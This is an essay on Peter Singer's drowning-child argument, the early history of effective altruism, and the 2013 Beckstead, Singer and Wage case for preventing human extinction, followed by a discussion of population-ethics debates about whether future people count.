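# Peter Singer, early effective altruism and the shift from aid toward AI risk

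## What is the drowning-child argument, and how did it lead to effective altruism?

Peter Singer is an Australian moral philosopher known for his work on what people in rich countries owe to the very poor, and on the treatment of animals. His most famous argument begins with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone walking past ought to wade in and save the child, even if their clothes get muddy, and Singer holds that people with money to spare have the same duty toward strangers dying of poverty abroad. The effective altruism movement drew on this argument and took shape in Oxford and the United States from about 2007. Its members use evidence and reasoning to find out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. They started mainly with charities that fight disease and poverty, and many later turned to AI safety, the technical and policy work meant to prevent serious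 harm from advanced AI systems.

### The argument of 1972

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about an emergency then under way. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, had made refugees of at least nine million people. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the whole world had so far given about £65 million. Britain, more generous than most, had given £14.75 million, at a time when it had already spent over £275 million on developing the Concorde airliner. Singer thought that nothing about the case was special except its size, and he built a general argument on it:

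1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, and much of what they would give up (new clothes, say, when the old ones still keep them warm) is of no comparable importance.
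4. So they ought to give the money, and they act wrongly if they keep it.

Singer does not defend the first step, and he remarks that readers who reject it can stop there. The third step is mostly a matter of fact, so the argument depends mainly on the second, the rescue principle.

Singer gives a strong and a weak version of that principle. The strong version is the one in the list. A sacrifice is comparable, for Singer, if it means causing something else about as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to bring about some good of similar importance. The weak version covers only very bad things, and it requires us to prevent them only if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer believes the strong version, but he offers the weak one because he thinks hardly anyone could deny it and because it is enough to establish a duty to help in Bengal.

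Under the strong version, a person should keep giving until one more pound would cause as much suffering at home as it would relieve abroad. Singer accepts that this would leave the giver almost as poor as a refugee. The weak version may let people stop much earlier, though he expected that even this would reduce spending on trivia so much that the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear. The philosopher John Arthur pointed out that what the weak version requires depends on what a person regards as morally significant, so someone who sincerely thinks that being fashionably dressed matters morally can satisfy it and give very little. In a later postscript, Singer agreed that this made the weak version too weak, and he stood by the strong one.

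In the formal argument, the pond is only an application of the weak version of Singer's principle, since the child's death would be very bad and muddy clothes are insignificant. Its larger role is to persuade, because almost everyone agrees, before hearing any principle, that we should save the child. A reader who then wants to keep the money has to find a morally relevant difference between the child in the water and the refugee in the camp. Singer considers two possible differences.

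One is distance. He replies that a neighbour's child ten yards off and a Bengali ten thousand miles off have the same claim, since under any principle of impartiality or equality we cannot count people for less because they are far away. He allows that nearness might once have mattered indirectly, because people could judge a neighbour's needs better than those of a famine victim in India and could deliver help more reliably. In his view, fast transport, instant communication and relief organisations with observers on the spot had removed most of that advantage.

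The other possible difference is that millions of other people could help just as well. Singer asks the reader to imagine bystanders around the pond who have noticed the child and are doing nothing. Their inaction may make a passer-by feel less guilty about walking on, but it does not justify doing so. He then considers a more careful version of the excuse, which holds that if everyone in comfortable circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and that no donor has a reason to give more than others in the same position, so no donor owes more than £5. Singer answers that this draws an unconditional conclusion from a hypothetical premise. The reasoning would hold if everyone did give £5, but most people will give nothing, and a donor who stops at £5 leaves suffering that a larger gift would have prevented. What others give still affects how much need remains, so people who give after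 large sums have come in may owe less.

Singer's claims about distance concern only distance in space. The people he wants to help are alive and in need when the money is sent, and he does not ask whether someone born a century from now has as strong a claim as someone on another continent. He does consider the future when he responds to people who argued that relief only postpones starvation, because the refugees saved today, or their children, will go hungry in a few years if the population keeps growing. He thought the evidence for this was good, and concluded that anyone persuaded by it should pay for population control instead of food. So he was willing to redirect money on the basis of a forecast. But the harm he wanted to prevent was still starvation, and he does not claim in the essay that it would be bad if future people never came to exist.

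People usually praise a donor for generosity and find no fault with someone who buys a new car instead. If Singer's argument works, giving in such cases is a duty rather than charity. He concludes that, given the state of the world, we ought to be working full time to relieve suffering of this kind. Critics have replied that nearness does matter morally, that the demand is too great, and that nobody has to do more than a fair share to make up for others who do less.

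### What the movement added

In 1972 Singer wrote mainly about whether people should give, and said little about where. He used the Bengal Relief Fund as his example and did not compare it with other funds. In the postscript, he adds that aid should be of "whatever type is most effective", and that agricultural development is usually a better long-term investment than food. Effective altruists made where to give their central question. They compare how much good each dollar does in different programmes, and they expect large differences.

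GiveWell, a charity evaluator in the United States, was the first organisation to work on the question in public. It began outside philosophy. GiveWell's *Our Story* describes the founders as eight friends in the finance industry who wanted to know where to donate and could not find out. According to *The Case for the Clear Fund*, GiveWell's 2007 business plan, they asked charities what they did with the money and what evidence there was that it worked. Charities mostly could not answer. An executive at one large organisation accused Holden Karnofsky, one of the eight, of running a scam. In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and made GiveWell a full-time project.

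By December of that year, GiveWell had compared applicants that save lives in Africa. In *Clear Fund Board of Directors*, it gave its board a rough estimate that the best applicant saved three to four times as many lives for the same money as the runner-up. If that is right, moving a gift from the runner-up to the best charity does about as much good as tripling or quadrupling the gift to the runner-up. GiveWell added that charities in its other causes differed more in how confident one could be about them than in the size of their effects.

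Such a finding does not follow from the rescue principle, nor does the principle settle how a donor should respond to it. Suppose that a sum of money would save one life through one charity and three through another. Choosing the second means giving up the life that the first would have saved, which is morally significant, so the weak version of the principle does not require the switch. That requires a further premise, that it is better to save more people when the cost is the same. Singer plainly accepts something like this, since he concludes that we ought to prevent as much suffering as we can, and few donors would dispute it when the choice is between one child's life and three. But effective altruism depends a good deal on the premise, and depends on it more as the things compared become less alike.

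GiveWell was at first wary of comparing charities with different kinds of goals. In its business plan, it promised to rank charities against each other only where their goals were comparable, and left donors to choose between, for instance, preventing deaths and providing education. Its initial focus was also partly domestic. GiveWell's *Go time* (2007) lists five causes for the first year. Two were in Africa: preventing death and extreme debilitation, and helping people to support themselves. The other three were in New York City and covered early childhood, schooling and employment.

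Global poverty was part of GiveWell's programme from the first year, and it became the main part because of GiveWell's research. Karnofsky (2009), in *Changes to research agenda*, told supporters that education would become a lower priority because health had "by far the most compelling track record of improving lives". In GiveWell's *Your Dollar Goes Further Overseas*, the staff explained that they too used to believe that charity starts at home. They changed their minds on learning that problems in the United States are complex and poorly understood, and that popular remedies often fail, while a child in the poorest countries may die for lack of a $10 bednet or a 5-cent packet of nutrients.

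### Oxford

Singer's influence is much easier to trace in Oxford. In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, decided to commit a large share of his income to effective charities. He was inspired by ethicists such as Singer, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*. Friends and colleagues wanted to do something similar, and that November Ord, his wife Bernadette Young and a fellow philosopher, William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away at least a tenth of their income. Within a year 64 people had joined and pledged a total of $21 million.

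Ord deliberately chose a tenth, far less than the strong rescue principle would require of someone on a comfortable salary. The University of Oxford's *Giving What We Can*, an official case study of his research, explains why. Ord had come to think that a person's long-term commitments matter most, and that agonising over each purchase achieves little. A fixed, achievable standard leaves people an allowance to live on without guilt, recalls the old practice of tithing, and is one that more people are likely to keep to. Ord set a stricter standard for choosing charities. In 2011 he gave a talk to Oxfam titled "How to Have Ten Thousand Times the Impact", and in a 2012 article he argued that choosing the most cost-effective programme is itself a moral imperative.

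Giving What We Can originally focused only on poverty. Members pledged to give to whichever organisations could best use the money "to fight poverty in developing countries". The LessWrong post *Giving What We Can* recounts that the organisation opened the pledge to other causes in late 2014, after long discussion.

The next step was from money to careers. In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, who were both about to graduate, gave a lecture on how to choose a job that does a lot of good. Several listeners changed their plans immediately, and some asked the speakers to start an organisation. That year they founded 80,000 Hours, which they ran part-time at first and with a full-time team from 2012. The name is the number of hours in a working life of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

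The two Oxford groups now wanted to hire staff, so they needed a parent legal entity and a name for it. They also needed a better term for people who tried to organise their lives around doing good, who had been half-jokingly using "super-hardcore do-gooder", according to MacAskill (2014), *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*. On 5 December 2011 the people around the two groups, seventeen by MacAskill's list, voted on names including Rational Altruist Community, Evidence-based Charity Association and Effective Utilitarian Community, and Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* gives 2011 as the founding year, and the organisation became a registered charity in 2012. Nobody had meant the name for public use, and MacAskill thought the idea too abstract to catch on. He believes that a TED talk by Singer, filmed in March 2013, permanently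 established the term. Commenters on his post pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had written "effective altruist" in 2007, and that the phrase appears on a wiki page from 2003.

In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (October 2026), Singer still credits the drowning-child thought experiment with helping to inspire the Oxford students who founded the movement. That claim is fair for Giving What We Can and what grew out of it, but doubtful for GiveWell. Joining the movement also doesn't commit anyone to Singer's view of duty. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill explains that the definition is not an attempt to describe "a fundamental aspect of morality". Someone can want to do the most good with a tenth of their income while denying that it would be wrong to keep the money.

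### From charities to causes

Once people compare charities by results, they soon want to compare whole problems. Effective altruists call a broad problem, such as global health, farm animal welfare or AI safety, a cause area. The range of cause areas was already widening in 2012, when 80,000 Hours helped to set up Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities roughly as GiveWell evaluates charities that help people. The encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism* (MacAskill and Pummer, 2020) opens with a list of problems that includes extreme poverty, climate change, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, artificial intelligence and factory farming.

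To compare such different things, people in the movement often use expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A programme certain to save 10 lives has an expected value of 10 lives; one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 20,000, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 20. Aid involves probabilities too, since someone who buys bednets slightly lowers many children's risk of dying and never learns which child would have died. The probabilities for bednets come from trials and death rates, but someone has to estimate those for a catastrophe that has never happened.

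The largest such catastrophe would be the end of the human species. Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period, such as the next hundred years. Existential risk also includes outcomes in which people survive but civilisation collapses for good, or humanity permanently loses most of its prospects in some other way. How much weight these risks deserve depends partly on how much the distant future counts. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the top one.

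None of these terms appears in the 1972 essay. Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage, two of the people who voted on the movement's name in 2011, joined Singer less than two years later in arguing publicly for reducing the risk of extinction.

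## What did Beckstead, Singer and Wage argue in 2013?

Beckstead, Singer and Wage (2013) argued in *Preventing human extinction* that extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involved, because it would also prevent future generations from existing. Singer, then a professor of bioethics at Princeton, posted the short essay online on 19 August. Nick Beckstead had just completed a philosophy doctorate at Rutgers University with a dissertation on the same subject, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Matt Wage, who had sent him extensive comments on the dissertation, had studied under Singer at Princeton and gone to work in finance so that he could give away more money.

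### A small chance of a very large loss

The essay begins with asteroids. NASA had already tracked most of the large ones near Earth, and could probably deflect one heading for us, perhaps with a nuclear strike. Beckstead, Singer and Wage put the chance that an asteroid big enough to cause extinction will hit this century at about one in a million. They then list engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies" as other threats. They give no probabilities for these, and claim only that there is some risk of extinction over the next couple of centuries. In his dissertation, Beckstead mentions researchers who see a more than 10% chance that a catastrophe will destroy humanity or its prospects in the next century, though he warns that such estimates are subjective and that people who study these risks may be unusually worried about them.

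Beckstead, Singer and Wage argue that we should reduce the risk of a truly catastrophic outcome, even an unlikely one, if we can do so at an acceptable cost. No sane person, they argue, would ignore a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown because it was only 1 in 1,000. They add that we can measure how bad a risk is by multiplying the probability of the outcome by how bad it would be.

This second claim goes well beyond the reactor example. Almost everyone will agree that a small risk of a large loss deserves some attention. Multiplying the probability of the loss by its size also determines how much attention the risk deserves, and if the loss is large enough, even a tiny reduction in the risk is very valuable. So the argument depends mostly on how bad extinction would be.

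Before turning to that, Beckstead, Singer and Wage argue that people can reduce the risk. Humanity got through the Cold War and reduced its stocks of nuclear weapons. Governments have built bunkers, set up systems to track the spread of disease, and made plans for dealing with climate change, though they have done far too little to carry those plans out. All of this could be improved, so people can probably reduce the risk further.

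That is plausible but vague. Governments did most of these things for other reasons, and it is hard to know how much any of them lowered the chance that everyone dies. Beckstead and colleagues admit that it is still hard to find specific projects worth supporting. They knew of no systematic comparison of the possible strategies, and they recommend doing or funding more research as the first step.

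At least one person had already tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of a single strategy. In *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, Matheny (2007) did so for preventing asteroid impacts large enough to wipe us out. He reasoned, much as the later essay does, that the probability may be very low but the expected value of prevention could be high, since it includes the value of all future human lives. Asteroid risk is easier to estimate than the risk from a technology nobody has built yet, because astronomers can count asteroids and work out their orbits.

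### The generations that would never live

Beckstead, Singer and Wage argued that the worst thing about human extinction is that there would be no future generations. Future people matter just as much as we do, they argued, and there could be very many of them. They considered this loss far worse than the painful deaths that billions of people would probably suffer.

Beckstead, Singer and Wage illustrate this with Toba, a supervolcano that erupted about 70,000 years ago. Many scientists believed that the eruption caused a "volcanic winter" and brought our ancestors close to extinction. If it had killed them all, the world would also have lost everyone who has lived since, which the authors put at about 3,000 generations and 100 billion people, along with everything those people achieved. The authors don't estimate how many would have died in the eruption itself, but even a million deaths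 would be only one for every 100,000 later lives. They find it plausible that the death and suffering would have been "trivial in comparison".

They argue that the same holds if we die out now. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, while Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, and people who settled in space might last much longer.

The example is hypothetical, so it works even if the eruption did less harm than scientists thought. But I doubt it applies to the future quite as easily as Beckstead, Singer and Wage suggest.

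Those 100 billion people include us and everyone we have ever heard of, and most of us are glad to have lived. In the dissertation, Beckstead describes actualism, a view that ignores only people who never exist. An actualist can agree that extinction at Toba would have been a terrible loss, because the people it would have prevented are real, but still give no weight to people who will never exist if we die out.

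The argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Beckstead, Singer and Wage do not name. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might last another billion years.

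Pettigrew (2022) puts rough numbers on this in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. If 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, there will be 10 billion billion years of human life. A war that kills 99% of people, followed by a recovery of up to a thousand years, would eliminate a little under 8,000 billion of those years. A war that kills everyone would eliminate over 9 billion billion more, which is more than a million times the loss from the first war.

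Once the totals are this large, tiny changes in probability can outweigh large benefits to people alive now. In Pettigrew's example, a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation has a 90% chance of giving ten children another 70 years of life each, or 630 expected years in total. Using the same money to reduce the risk of extinction instead lowers that risk by one in a million billion, which adds about 9,000 expected years of life.

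Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, had considered a still larger future in *Astronomical waste* (2003). He argued that advanced technology could sustain an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay in developing it has a huge opportunity cost. But he concluded that utilitarians should care more about making it safe than about developing it quickly, because the probability that people eventually settle the universe matters far more than when they do. Beckstead and colleagues also call the loss of future generations an opportunity cost.

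Pettigrew sets out the arithmetic in order to attack one step, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. He imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, so the expected number is 50. She would maximize expected value by gambling, but a cautious person might reasonably take the 49. Pettigrew thinks that moral choices should also allow for caution, and that this can reverse the case against extinction. Money spent on securing a long happy future also slightly raises the chance of a long miserable one, since it may make the future long without making it happy. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might then do better to hasten extinction.

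He expects that conclusion to trouble many readers and considers ways to resist it. Lara Buchak, whose theory of risk he uses, had reached almost the opposite conclusion in a 2019 lecture. She argued that if we have to choose between reducing the chance of extinction and improving the health of people alive now, we must try to avert extinction. Much seems to depend on how seriously one takes the possibility of a terrible future.

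Beckstead had found another problem with multiplying an outcome's value by its probability. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, then any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. A health programme would then rank below anything that made eternal bliss very slightly more likely. Beckstead calls this fanaticism and admits in his dissertation that he has no solution, but the essay does not mention the problem.

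### Can it be good for someone to exist?

A reader can accept all of the arithmetic and still reply that people who never exist lose nothing. One commenter under the essay made exactly this point, writing that future generations "don't exist yet and therefore have nothing to lose". The authors had anticipated it. They describe people who think that avoiding extinction matters only for those alive today and those who are going to exist anyway. This is the prior-existence view, to which Singer himself had once been drawn. Their argument against it runs as follows:

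1. Causing someone to exist can be bad for that person. If a woman knows that a child conceived in the next few months will have several painful diseases and die very young, conceiving then would be bad for the child.
2. Suppose that causing someone to exist can never be good for that person.
3. Then anyone who has a child risks harming it, and no possible benefit to the child can outweigh the risk.
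4. So it appears to be wrong to have children, even for parents who can expect the child to be happy.
5. That is implausible, so causing someone to exist can be good for that person.

Beckstead, Singer and Wage acknowledge that the philosophers Arthur Schopenhauer and David Benatar accept the fourth step. Most people don't, and for them the argument has some force. It challenges what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, which combines the beliefs that we have a duty not to create miserable people and that we have no duty to create happy ones. Many people find both beliefs obvious.

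The best reply is that happiness can count in a way the third step leaves out. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, distinguishes reasons that require us to act from reasons that only permit us to. Suppose you can save a stranger from a boulder only by putting your legs in its path and losing them. The stranger's life is a reason that would normally require you to help. The loss of your legs permits you to refuse, but you may still help. Pummer thinks a possible person's happiness is the second kind of reason, which can make it permissible to create them but never makes it wrong not to.

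He applies this to risk with an imaginary button that would create a woman called Amy. She would have a 99% chance of 60 happy years and a 1% chance of a life of only six months, all of it suffering. The small chance of suffering is a weak reason of the kind that can require us not to press the button, and the large chance of happiness is a strong reason of the kind that can permit us to press it. So we may press it or not, just as people do nothing wrong by having happy children or by choosing to have none. The distinction between these two kinds of reason comes from the philosopher Joshua Gert. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, had already used it to argue that the good lives in a mixed population can justify creating it even though a few of its members will have bad lives.

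Pummer can even grant Beckstead, Singer and Wage their fifth step. He accepts that a happy person's existence gives us something to say, from that person's own point of view, in favour of having created them, but he denies that this puts us under any pressure to create them. Beckstead, Singer and Wage move quickly from the claim that it is not bad to have children who will probably be happy to the claim that it is good to ensure that our descendants exist, but their argument about parents supports only the first claim.

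On Pummer's account, suffering requires us to act while happiness only permits it because a miserable person can complain of having been created, but a happy person we never create doesn't exist to complain. Beckstead had considered a similar idea in his dissertation and saw no reason to give complaints more weight than their opposite. If we don't create the miserable child, nobody benefits from our restraint either. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, offers a different defence, arguing that our reasons to make people well off are conditional on their existing. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise this defence but find it more plausible than earlier attempts. The dispute is still open, and the essay was probably too short to settle it.

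Pummer's reply is about which acts are wrong, and he makes no claim about which outcomes are better. Beckstead, Singer and Wage were asking in 2013 how bad extinction would be. Someone could agree with them that extinction would make the world enormously worse and also agree with Pummer that the happiness of possible people does not oblige us to prevent it.

To resist the essay's claim about value, a critic needs an asymmetry about value: miserable lives make the world worse, but happy ones don't make it better. This seems to lead straight back to the fourth step on a larger scale. Any long future will contain some miserable people, and if the happy ones count for nothing, extinction looks like an improvement. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that this doesn't follow. He compares three outcomes, in which the numbers stand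 for how well each person's life goes and anything below zero is a life not worth living:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B adds to A two people whose lives are worth living, so according to the asymmetry, B is neither better nor worse than A. C is plausibly better than B, since Csaba gains four and Beom-seok loses only two. If so, C cannot be worse than A, because B is no worse than A. This holds even though C contains a miserable life. In a case like this, the happy life makes up for the miserable one, although adding a happy life alone would not have made things better.

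But additional happy lives can cancel out good things too. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: Afryea lives alone at welfare level 5, Afryea lives at 6 and Beom-seok at 1, or both live at 5. The third is better than the second because it is equal and has a higher total. On the asymmetry, the third is no better than the first. So the second cannot be better than the first either, even though Afryea gains and Beom-seok has a life worth living. A critic who takes this route no longer has to welcome extinction, but may have trouble explaining why survival would be better, even if every future life were good.

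Beckstead's dissertation offers a more direct test. In his example, everyone agrees to have no children, nobody is upset by the decision, and everyone now alive becomes slightly better off as a result. Humanity then dies out. Beckstead follows his supervisor, Larry Temkin, in thinking that this would be bad. If you agree, you have a stronger reason to accept the essay's conclusion than the argument about parents provides. But you might think it bad because, as some philosophers hold, humanity is valuable in the way that other existing things are, and we should conserve it. On that account extinction is a great loss, but the loss need not grow with the number of people who might have lived, so Pettigrew's billions of billions of years add little to the argument.

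### What the authors left open

The essay ends with a hopeful picture of an astronomically large number of generations living "rich and fulfilling lives". Beckstead, Singer and Wage base this hope on the moral and intellectual progress of the last couple of centuries. In his dissertation, Beckstead leans the same way but treats it as an open question whether the future will contain more good than bad. The essay also leaves animals out of the calculation, which is odd given that Singer helped to write it. As Mogensen points out, some philosophers have doubted that human extinction would be bad because of how humans treat animals.

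AI does not appear in the essay either. Beckstead, Singer and Wage refer to "dangerous future technologies", a phrase Beckstead had also used in his dissertation and in his proposal for it, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, but they don't specify which technologies they mean. Their practical suggestions are about asteroids, bunkers, disease surveillance, greenhouse gases, nuclear weapons and stronger world institutions, so a reader who was fully convinced in 2013 could have donated only to asteroid tracking.

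Beckstead, Singer and Wage also don't mention the drowning child or appeal to the rescue principle. They bring up poverty in a list of questions they call hard to answer. They ask how high a priority reducing the risk of extinction is, how much we should spend on it, and where it fits among the other things we should be doing, "like helping the global poor". They also ask whether this work competes with ordinary humanitarian aid, or whether aid would itself be the best protection, because people with better lives and more power to act could deal with the danger on their own. They refer readers to the website of The Life You Can Save, Singer's project on global poverty, and say they won't try to address these questions.

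Beckstead had already argued in the proposal that reducing existential risk was probably the most urgent global priority, ahead of even the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries. In the dissertation, he defended the broader thesis that what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for the path our descendants follow over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. Preventing extinction is one way to improve that path, and a lasting improvement in people's values might be another.

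He assumes that a period of history in which people live good lives is better than an empty one, that the value a period adds does not depend on when it occurs or what happens in other periods, and that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. He then gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion. Multiplying these chances by 100 trillion years gives an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would therefore add at least 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. By comparison, an extraordinary humanitarian success that made the present century go twice as well would add the value of one century.

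The two 1% figures are guesses, as Beckstead more or less says when he explains that he thinks going lower would be overconfident. He also writes that he doesn't have great confidence in his thesis. The comparison leaves out the long-term effects of helping people now, which he calls ripple effects. For example, a child cured of blindness may grow up to be more productive, and so may the people that child later helps.

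Taking these effects seriously led Beckstead to a conclusion in tension with the movement's early work on poverty. Rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so he now found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. In practice, it usually costs far less to save a life where people are poor. Still, GiveWell's staff had looked overseas because they thought a dollar did more good there, and they were counting the benefits to the people they helped, not the wider effects that Beckstead proposed to count.

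Ripple effects might also favour ordinary good works. Beckstead makes a rough calculation in which faster development gets humanity through a dangerous century in 99 years instead of 100. He assumes a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers in that time, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this leads to extinction. If the shorter period lowers the risk of war by a hundredth, the risk of extinction falls by one in 100 million, which adds 100 expected years of civilisation. He adds that a similar calculation could show a loss of 100 years from faster development. Beckstead had thus already worked on whether improving the lives of people alive today is the best protection against extinction, and he did not know the answer.

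## How did Singer come to count the lives of future people?

Singer only later came to regard people who never come to exist as a loss. In 1976 he defended an alternative to the idea that adding happy people makes the world better, but he abandoned that alternative after Derek Parfit criticised it. He then remained unsure for decades. By 2011 he had rejected the prior-existence view but was not confident of any theory to replace it.

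### Two ways of counting

In the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), a textbook first published in 1980, Singer compares two views about whose happiness matters. On the total view, we should maximize total pleasure minus pain, whether by making existing beings happier or by creating more happy ones. The prior-existence view counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we choose, but that still includes many future people. A child who will be born in 2090 no matter what we do today counts as much as a child alive now.

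Suppose the last hundred people are deciding whether to have children. Without children they will have more time to enjoy themselves, and each will have a life worth 72 on some scale of wellbeing. If they raise a hundred children, each parent's life will be worth 70, and so will each child's. Nobody minds being the last generation, and nobody dies early. On the prior-existence view only the existing hundred count, so they should let humanity end, because their lives total 7,200 without children and 7,000 with them. On the total view the children count too, so having them raises the total from 7,200 to 14,000, and every further generation like it adds another 7,000. The views disagree here only because the ending is painless. If a disaster were about to kill the hundred, both would give a strong reason to stop it.

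Singer thinks that the total view and the prior-existence view both have consequences that are hard to accept. He describes a couple for whom the costs of having children (slower careers, no backcountry hiking for some years) exactly balance the joys. On the total view, the happiness their children would probably have is a significant reason to go ahead, but Singer doubts that many couples would see it as one. The prior-existence view is closer to what most people think about this case. But it also implies that the misery of a child with a terrible inherited disease would be no reason against conceiving that child. Singer's best reply is that the parents do nothing directly wrong by conceiving, but that someone ought to end the child's life once it exists. He calls this paradoxical at best. The problem is worse where euthanasia is a serious crime, because the parents may then have an overriding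 reason not to end the child's life, even though they had no reason to avoid conceiving the child.

The total view also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* describes this as the conclusion that for any world there is a better one in which nobody has a life that is more than barely worth living. For example, the total view ranks a world of a hundred million people with a welfare of 1 each above a world of a million people with a welfare of 80 each, because the totals are 100 million and 80 million.

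### An early attempt

Singer told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 that he first came across these problems through Parfit's teaching at Oxford. He attempted a solution in *A Utilitarian Population Principle*, which appeared in the 1976 collection *Ethics and Population*. He has since described the paper as a defence of something like a person-affecting view. On such a view, what matters is whether a choice makes people better or worse off, not the total amount of happiness. In its simplest form, the view gives us no reason to regret that someone never existed, because not existing has made nobody worse off.

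*On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit's paper in the same collection, replied to Singer and to the philosopher Jan Narveson, who also favoured a person-affecting principle. Parfit said he would only sketch some of the difficulties they still faced, and that most people who give any weight to a utilitarian principle face them too. Singer told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2019), in *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, that Parfit's criticism was "devastating" and that he felt unable to answer it adequately. Singer more or less dropped the view, and from then on he was "just uncertain about this issue".

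The issue came up in *Practical Ethics* mainly because of animals. In the chapter *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) quotes the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen, who wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without it there would be hardly any pigs. If it is good to create a happy pig, then a farmer who kills one painlessly and breeds another just as happy seems to have left the world no worse. Singer calls this the replaceability argument. It does not justify factory farms, where the animals' lives are more of a burden to them than a benefit. But on the total view the argument is hard to reject in principle, and it seems to apply to more than pigs.

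In the first edition, Singer tentatively suggested a compromise, which Ingmar Persson discusses in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*. The total view would apply to beings that can feel but are not self-conscious, and the prior-existence view to self-conscious beings. One happy fish could then replace another, but one person could not replace another. Singer was writing about killing, not extinction, but the future generations lost if humanity died out would have been self-conscious, so under this compromise their absence would presumably not have counted as a loss.

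He dropped the suggestion in the second edition, in 1993, and relied on preference utilitarianism alone. Preference utilitarians judge an action by whether its consequences satisfy or frustrate what the people and animals affected want. Singer told Kendall in an interview for *The Sun* magazine that the older test of maximising happiness and minimising suffering was "a little too narrow". The philosopher Jean Kazez (2011), in *The Empty Universe*, compared the second and third editions and listed the total view among the ideas that Singer already held in the second. On her reading, he had come to think that both views had problems but the prior-existence view had worse ones.

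### The trouble with the prior-existence view

In the third edition, Singer argues against the prior-existence view with two cases adapted from Parfit. The first involves two women. One is three months pregnant, and unless she takes a harmless pill, her child will have a significant disability but still a life worth living. The other is not yet pregnant. If she conceives in the next three months, her child will have the same disability, which nobody can treat. If she waits, she will have a child without it. Most people will agree that the first woman should take the pill and that the second should wait. If both ignore the advice, the first woman's child can complain that she made its life worse. If the second woman's child makes the same complaint, she can reply that if she had waited, she would have had a different child.

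Singer then applies this to climate change. Under a policy he calls Business As Usual, we burn the cheapest fuel, we and our grandchildren live well, and people some centuries from now live much worse, though their lives are still worth living. Under Sustainability, we give up a little and they do far better. The policy also affects where people work and travel, and so who has children with whom. Eventually, entirely different people are born under the two policies. Nobody in the twenty-third century could then complain that Business As Usual had made them worse off, because under Sustainability they would not have existed. On the prior-existence view it is difficult to see what is wrong with Business As Usual, but Singer is sure that something is. He concludes that the view is "clearly not adequate" for some of these questions.

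This is a good objection to the prior-existence view, but it is weaker support for the total view. In both cases someone will exist either way, and we compare how well different people would live. You can think that whoever lives in 2300 should have a good life without thinking it would be bad if nobody lived then. The philosopher Leslie Francis made much the same point in a response published with the chapter. She doubted that we should explain what is wrong with unsustainable policies by saying that bringing extra people into existence has intrinsic value. Singer himself says only that explaining the second woman's mistake in this way means rejecting the prior-existence view for the total view "or something closer to it".

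### A party to end the species

Extinction tests this directly, because no other people would replace those who never live. In *Should This Be the Last Generation?*, a *New York Times* column, Singer (2010) asked readers to imagine that everyone now alive agreed to be sterilised. Nobody would be worse off, and we could enjoy ourselves without feeling guilty about climate change, since the people it would have harmed most would never exist. Singer was responding to David Benatar, who argues that bringing someone into existence harms them if they suffer but doesn't benefit them if they are happy.

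Singer thought it would be wrong to choose a world with no sentient beings, because he judged that life is worth living for most people and was optimistic that humans, if they survive for another century or two, will bring about a world with far less suffering. But he ended the column by asking, among other questions, whether the interests of a future child are a reason to bring that child into existence.

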